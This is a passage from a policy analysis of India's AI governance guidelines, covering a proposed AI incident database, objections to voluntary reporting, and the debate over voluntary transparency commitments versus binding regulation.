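The draft expressly counts discriminatory outcomes as AI incidents, so it would cover a fault that made a bank's AI model discriminate. A state-owned bank would presumably count as a public-sector organisation and have to report the fault to the Technical Secretariat, while a private bank could choose not to report the same fault. The secretariat could pass what it learned to the coordination committee, where the RBI was likely to have a seat.

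Under the final guidelines, neither bank has to report. If the RBI kept a local database, either bank could report to it confidentially, and the national database would collect the record from there. The case easily qualifies as an incident under the glossary's definition, because it is an unintended outcome that may violate legal rights. Under the OECD's definition, the bank's lawyers could argue that a refused loan is not one of the listed harms, unless the discrimination amounts to a violation of human rights. The workers could complain to the bank or report to the database themselves, but each would know only about their own rejection.

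Under the rules in force in December 2026, no known national database would receive the report. CERT-In's six-hour rule does not apply to an ordinary modelling mistake. It would apply if an outsider had corrupted the training data, because that would compromise the data's integrity, though the harm to the workers would be the same. The mistake is not a breach under the data protection law either, because the bank was authorised to use the data and kept it confidential.

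The RBI supervises the bank and can ask about the model. Its committee on AI in finance recommended a tiered system for reporting AI failures, including bias, and the RBI published a sample incident form with the committee's report. But a recommendation alone does not oblige a bank to fill in the form. The bank could correct the model without telling the RBI or the workers it had turned away.

### Objections to the database

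Rautray objected that the subcommittee had proposed separate reporting for AI incidents without showing why the existing rules on data breaches were inadequate. The subcommittee should have explained this, but the loan example suggests that they are inadequate, because security rules cover attacks and leaks, and much of the harm from AI involves neither. The objection is stronger where the categories overlap. A company whose AI system is attacked might have to file one report with CERT-In and another with its regulator's database, so the two systems should at least use the same form.

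A more serious worry is that voluntary reporting will miss many incidents. Companies gain little from describing their own failures, and the most careful ones may report the most and so look the worst. Agarwal and Nene (2026), in *A federated architecture for sector-led AI governance*, warned that it was still undefined how a system with several databases would work in practice, which risked underreporting in critical sectors such as power and telecommunications. Avinash Agarwal was a member of the drafting committee. The final guidelines did not solve the problem, since they provide neither a finished schema nor an operator.

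Compulsory reporting would help bring out incidents that companies prefer to keep quiet, but it would miss those they haven't noticed. In October 2026 CERT-In found that most of the companies targeted by AI models and agents did not know their networks had been breached, according to Business Standard's *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* (2026). Bias can be even harder to detect than a break-in, because each individual decision may look normal. Raju and Ravindran's plan to combine company reports with citizen complaints and automated news searches is therefore better than relying on companies alone.

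Gaps in reporting also limit what the database can measure. To learn how often AI risks occur in India, as the subcommittee wanted, officials would need to know how many AI systems are in use and what share of their failures people report. Without this, a rise in reports about hospitals could mean either that hospitals had become more dangerous or just that they were reporting more of their failures. The database would still be useful for finding new kinds of failure and studying their causes, which doesn't require a complete count.

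Finally, India might be duplicating work done elsewhere. *India's Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (2025), from the Internet Governance Project, notes that many organisations around the world already maintain such databases. One of them, the AI Incident Database, had entries numbered up to at least 1,697 by September 2026. Anyone can search it or submit a case, and India could import its records and use its categories at little cost.

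A public collection that draws on news reports will rarely include a fault that a bank found and fixed privately, and it may miss failures covered only in Indian regional languages. Confidential reports to a government could fill some of those gaps. India has few models to copy. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) reported that the United States had no central federal database of AI incidents in December 2025, when a nonprofit called the Future Society was campaigning for one. The best argument for an Indian database is that it could collect information that companies and regulators hold and journalists cannot get, but voluntary reporting gives companies little reason to share it.

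## Voluntary commitments on transparency

The incident database can work only if companies report their failures. The subcommittee's fourth proposal also asked companies to disclose ordinary facts about their AI systems before anything went wrong. The drafting committee expanded this into a plan for self-regulation, with rewards for participating firms and several kinds of pressure on firms that broke their commitments. A year later, the government was preparing to consult on regulation.

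### What the subcommittee asked of industry

The Technical Secretariat would have led the talks with companies. In passages quoted by Dadhich and colleagues, the subcommittee wanted this work to start with a check on whether the reports that companies already published were good enough. Summaries by Rishikaa and Singh and in the news report that SFIT Library reposted show what companies might then promise to do:

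- state what each system is for
- publish regular transparency reports
- test and monitor the quality of their data, the robustness of their models and the results
- check that their measures for managing data actually work
- "red-team" their systems, meaning attack them deliberately to find faults, using both their own staff and outsiders
- have qualified outside experts review their processes

Mondaq's summary adds model cards, which are short documents describing a model's uses, test results and known weaknesses.

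Suppose a company sells clinics in Tamil Nadu an app that asks patients about their symptoms. A clinic would learn from a statement of purpose whether the app is meant to diagnose illness or only sort patients by urgency. Tests of the data could show whether it included enough Tamil speakers. Red-teamers would try to make the app give dangerous advice, and an outside reviewer would check the company's results.

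The commitments could vary by sector, and the subcommittee wanted companies to have the flexibility to choose measures that were "meaningful and implementable". It also wanted transparency from government users of AI, such as law enforcement. The Centre for Internet & Society praised this, partly because it would put pressure on the companies that supply the police.

The subcommittee recommended transparency across the whole industry and additional "baseline commitments for high capability/widely deployed systems". Capability and reach are separate criteria, since a research model that can find flaws in software may have a few hundred users, while a simple chatbot on a ticket-booking site may have millions. The subcommittee had also warned that classifying systems purely by computing power or data might not work, because risk depends on how people use them. The secretariat would therefore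 have needed more than a computing threshold to decide which systems to include.

Rishikaa and Singh complained that the subcommittee did not spell out its transparency requirements or explain how to reduce the risks of "black box" systems, whose workings even their developers cannot fully explain. Dadhich and colleagues thought this opacity might make the commitments hard to keep. The objection is fair for any promise to explain individual decisions, but most of the listed commitments don't require such explanations. A company can state an app's purpose, count its errors in Tamil and publish the results without knowing why the model made each error.

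### How the drafting committee widened the plan

The drafting committee's final guidelines, published by MeitY, list four kinds of voluntary measure. Industry pledges, the subcommittee's main interest, are one of the four.

| Measure | What it involves | The committee's example |
|---|---|---|
| **Responsible AI principles** | An organisation adopts non-binding rules for its own use of AI | Nasscom's playbook for developers |
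| **Technical standards** | Standards bodies issue technical guidelines | The Telecommunication Engineering Centre's standard for rating fairness |
| **Voluntary commitments** | Companies or mixed groups make joint pledges, and usually disclose what they did to honour them | The code of conduct for advanced AI from the G7's Hiroshima process |
| **Audits** | Firms assess themselves or bring in outsiders, and disclose the result as a certification mark | Certification of AI tools in telecoms, education, health and law |

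The committee wanted the measures to match the risk. A low-risk application might need only transparency reports and a way to complain, while a high-risk one in health or finance might need more. This answered a criticism by Dadhich and colleagues, who had said that without risk tiers, the subcommittee's approach could burden harmless products and regulate dangerous ones too lightly.

But the committee did not write the risk classification that this approach needs. Its action plan schedules the classification before the incident database that was meant to inform it, so officials would have to produce the first version with little evidence of harm in India.

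The committee suggested four incentives for companies to join. Firms that adopted voluntary safeguards could get access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can test products with some legal immunity. The government could recognise them publicly through certifications, ratings or endorsements, and give them technical help and toolkits. Venture capital could go to firms with responsible practices, although the committee did not say who would direct it. Sandboxes and toolkits would help a startup most. A large foreign company has its own engineers and lawyers, and would probably care more about its reputation.

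#### Holding firms to their word

The committee recognised that promises with no legal force need some other form of pressure, and listed six:

- **Transparency reports.** Firms publish red-teaming results, impact assessments or the steps they have taken to reduce risk.
- **Self-certification.** Firms have auditors or standards bodies validate their results.
- **Internal policies.** Firms write their commitments into their terms of service.
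- **Committee hearings.** Regulators and parliamentary bodies question firms about their voluntary efforts.
- **Peer monitoring.** Competitors and civil society watch for violations and report them.
- **Techno-legal measures.** Firms build compliance into the design of their systems.

Some of these voluntary commitments could become partly enforceable once a company uses them to attract customers. The committee noted elsewhere that India's Consumer Protection Act covers misleading advertising about how well an AI service performs. If a company falsely advertises that outside experts have tested its app for bias, the consumer authority could order a correction or impose a penalty.

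The weakest part of the plan is an exception for confidential information. The committee asked companies to publish reports on the risk of harm to people and society in India, but said that reports containing sensitive or proprietary information should go confidentially to the relevant regulator. There are good reasons to keep some information secret, such as an unfixed security flaw, but almost any test result could count as proprietary, and the committee did not say who would decide. Competitors and civil society cannot use confidential reports to check whether companies are keeping their promises. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot may also have no sectoral regulator to report to. A better rule would require a public version of every report, with the sensitive parts removed.

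### Where the guidelines go beyond voluntary action

Several passages in the final guidelines do not fit a purely voluntary approach. The committee expected some measures to become mandatory in time. In its recommendations on accountability, it also called for the government to "mandate grievance redressal mechanisms" and to "impose obligations" on developers, deployers and users in proportion to their role and the risk. In the discussion before those recommendations, it said only that organisations "should" set up complaint channels.

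These passages describe what the committee wanted but create no duties. To make a complaint channel compulsory, the government would need a new law or rule, or a regulator would have to use its existing powers. Companies can still see from the stronger wording what to expect, and a firm that builds a good complaints system now would have less to change later.

After listing the six forms of pressure, the committee wrote that MeitY "may publish a schedule" for compliance, and gave a period of 9 to 12 months. This could mean that MeitY would publish the schedule within that time or that companies would comply within it. Either way, the period ended in early November 2026, a year after the guidelines came out. The wording did not require MeitY to publish a schedule, and it is unclear whether it ever did.

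### The argument for self-regulation

*Making AI Self-Regulation Work*, the fullest Indian defence of this approach, came out in April 2025, between the draft and the final text. Amlan Mohanty wrote it for CeRAI, Ravindran's centre at IIT Madras. He defined self-regulation by five conditions: firms join freely, the rules create no legal obligations, breaking them brings no civil or criminal penalty, the measures are flexible, and government and civil society take part alongside industry.

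Mohanty argued that the industry knows its own technology and can change a code of practice faster than a legislature can amend a statute. Common norms would help Indian firms that are at different stages with AI and answer to different regulators, and make it easier for them to sell abroad. Regulators with few staff could concentrate on the most dangerous uses. The government would also learn how companies behave before deciding what to prohibit. This last point is persuasive because Indian officials have little systematic evidence about AI failures.

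He did not think companies would do all this unprompted. He wanted the government to start and endorse the voluntary codes, reward firms that joined, and give the AI Safety Institute a role in guiding them. The drafting committee, which included him, adopted much of this. It used his three types of self-regulation, added audits as a fourth, and closely followed his list of forms of pressure.

The committee left two of Mohanty's stronger ideas out of its incentives and forms of pressure. He suggested that the government could require firms to adopt a voluntary code before they could win public contracts or funding from the IndiaAI Mission. This would matter far more than a toolkit to a company that wants to sell software to state hospitals. He also suggested exploring industry-run "self-regulatory organisations" for high-risk sectors in the long term. Such a body could enforce the code by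 expelling members that broke it.

The committee and Mohanty also disagreed about what should follow self-regulation. He called it a comprehensive approach in its own right and said people should not treat it as a step towards binding rules. The committee saw it as a first step, after which "binding legal enforcement may be necessary". The committee's position is easier to defend because the possibility of a law gives companies a reason to take a voluntary code seriously.

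Mohanty drew on interviews with more than a dozen unnamed experts. They generally accepted the need for self-regulation but disagreed about its scope. Some wanted binding rules for high-risk uses, while others thought voluntary rules were enough. Policymakers wanted companies to adapt global principles to Indian society, but companies said this was hard to do. Most agreed that a code should cover harmful output, but they disagreed about how it should treat training data and copyright. Many preferred to start with a few large "anchor" firms. That would be practical, since a handful of companies supply the models behind many Indian products, but it could miss a small firm selling a risky tool to hospitals.

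### The argument against relying on it

An article in Tech Policy Press argued in January 2025 that self-regulation would not bring enough accountability or transparency, and that the subcommittee's repeated support for it could weaken the rest of the draft. The Centre for Internet & Society thought the subcommittee's measures would help people understand what developers do, but wanted companies to take responsibility as well as disclose information. It proposed audits to achieve both.

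Its own survey suggests that audits are feasible. In early 2024, 77 percent of the healthcare institutions and 64 percent of the technology companies surveyed said they audited or evaluated their data privacy and security measures. These figures are self-reported, however, and a hospital that checks who can open its patient files has not necessarily checked whether its diagnostic software works equally well for men and women. The drafting committee added audits to its list but left them voluntary.

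The best evidence on whether companies keep such promises comes from the United States. Wang, Huang and colleagues used public disclosures to score 16 companies on eight voluntary commitments they had made to the White House in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 percent, and the average was 54 percent. A low score doesn't prove that a company broke a commitment, because it may have done the work without publishing anything, but a company that promised transparency breaks that promise by not publishing.

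The results support parts of both arguments. Some companies did much that no law required, so voluntary commitments have some value. But the gap between the leader and the average suggests that the commitments work unevenly, and customers of the weaker firms get less protection. Wang and colleagues could measure this only because the commitments were specific and the evidence was public. If Indian companies send their reports confidentially to regulators, nobody outside government will be able to repeat the measurement.

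The drafting committee's own example of a voluntary commitment, the reporting framework of the Hiroshima process that the G7 countries launched in 2023, has similar problems. Brookings, an American think tank, studied the framework and recommended making it better known, being clearer about who the reports are for, and checking the information in them more thoroughly. The Indian committee wanted reports that both regulators and ordinary users could understand. One document is unlikely to serve both well, because a regulator may want error rates for each language, while a patient needs to know whether to trust a health app's advice.

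Another objection is that a single set of commitments cannot suit every use of AI. The Internet Governance Project pointed out that machine learning is used for tasks as different as blocking spam, diagnosing disease and driving cars. Dadhich and colleagues wanted disclosure rules tailored to each sector and to the effect of each use on society, with regular government updates as global standards changed. They also wanted the rules to distinguish products sold to other businesses from those sold to consumers. This last distinction is less useful than it looks, because products sold to businesses can still affect consumers, as when a bank refuses someone a loan using a credit-scoring model it bought from another company.

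The drafting committee left most of the detail to sectoral regulators. This works for banks and insurers, but not for general-purpose models used across many sectors. A sensible compromise would be to require the makers of the most widely used systems to publish a short report covering purpose, test results and known weaknesses, and to let each sector's regulator decide what else to require. This would keep much of the flexibility that Mohanty values, and companies could no longer gain an advantage by disclosing nothing.

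### Pledges and the move towards binding rules

India obtained a set of company pledges in February 2026, although not through a secretariat. Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, according to Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*. Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* described them as voluntary pledges to widen access to the most advanced AI and promote its responsible use, in a partnership between global and Indian AI companies. Vaishnaw said the focus would be on using AI in healthcare, agriculture, education and public services.

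These aims are more about spreading AI than about the disclosures the subcommittee had in mind. A company could help many farmers use its chatbot without publishing how often the chatbot gives bad advice.

The government was less patient with deepfakes. The drafting committee had called them a "growing menace" and recommended new standards for proving where content came from, with further legal measures if necessary. That same February, the government chose binding rules, including the three-hour deadline for platforms to remove AI-generated content that an authority has flagged. Those rules deal with content already in circulation, and the removal deadline does not require developers to disclose how they tested the model that produced it.

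In April, officials expected the AIGEG to push for a common legal framework for AI companies, and on 8 October Vaishnaw promised the consultation paper on regulation within a month. Aryan (2026), in *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*, listed its planned themes as safety, a "human-first" approach, skills, inclusion and limits on harm. According to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026), the paper would be the basis for a techno-legal framework for regulating AI.

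IANS reported that Vaishnaw also said that day that legislation alone could not govern AI and that industry would have to take the main responsibility for dealing with its risks. A law along these lines might turn some of the committee's voluntary measures into duties and leave companies to decide how to carry them out. The consultation would then need to settle which companies must report, whether the public can read the reports, and what happens to a company that doesn't comply, all of which the guidelines left open.

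The paper was due by about 8 November and had still not appeared on 6 December. MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, and Hindustan Times noted that it came amid global concern about AI and encryption. The day before, Anthropic and OpenAI had jointly announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Such news is a poor reason to postpone a consultation, even though it may well change what a law should contain, because the ministry could publish its questions now and revise its proposals as the answers came in.
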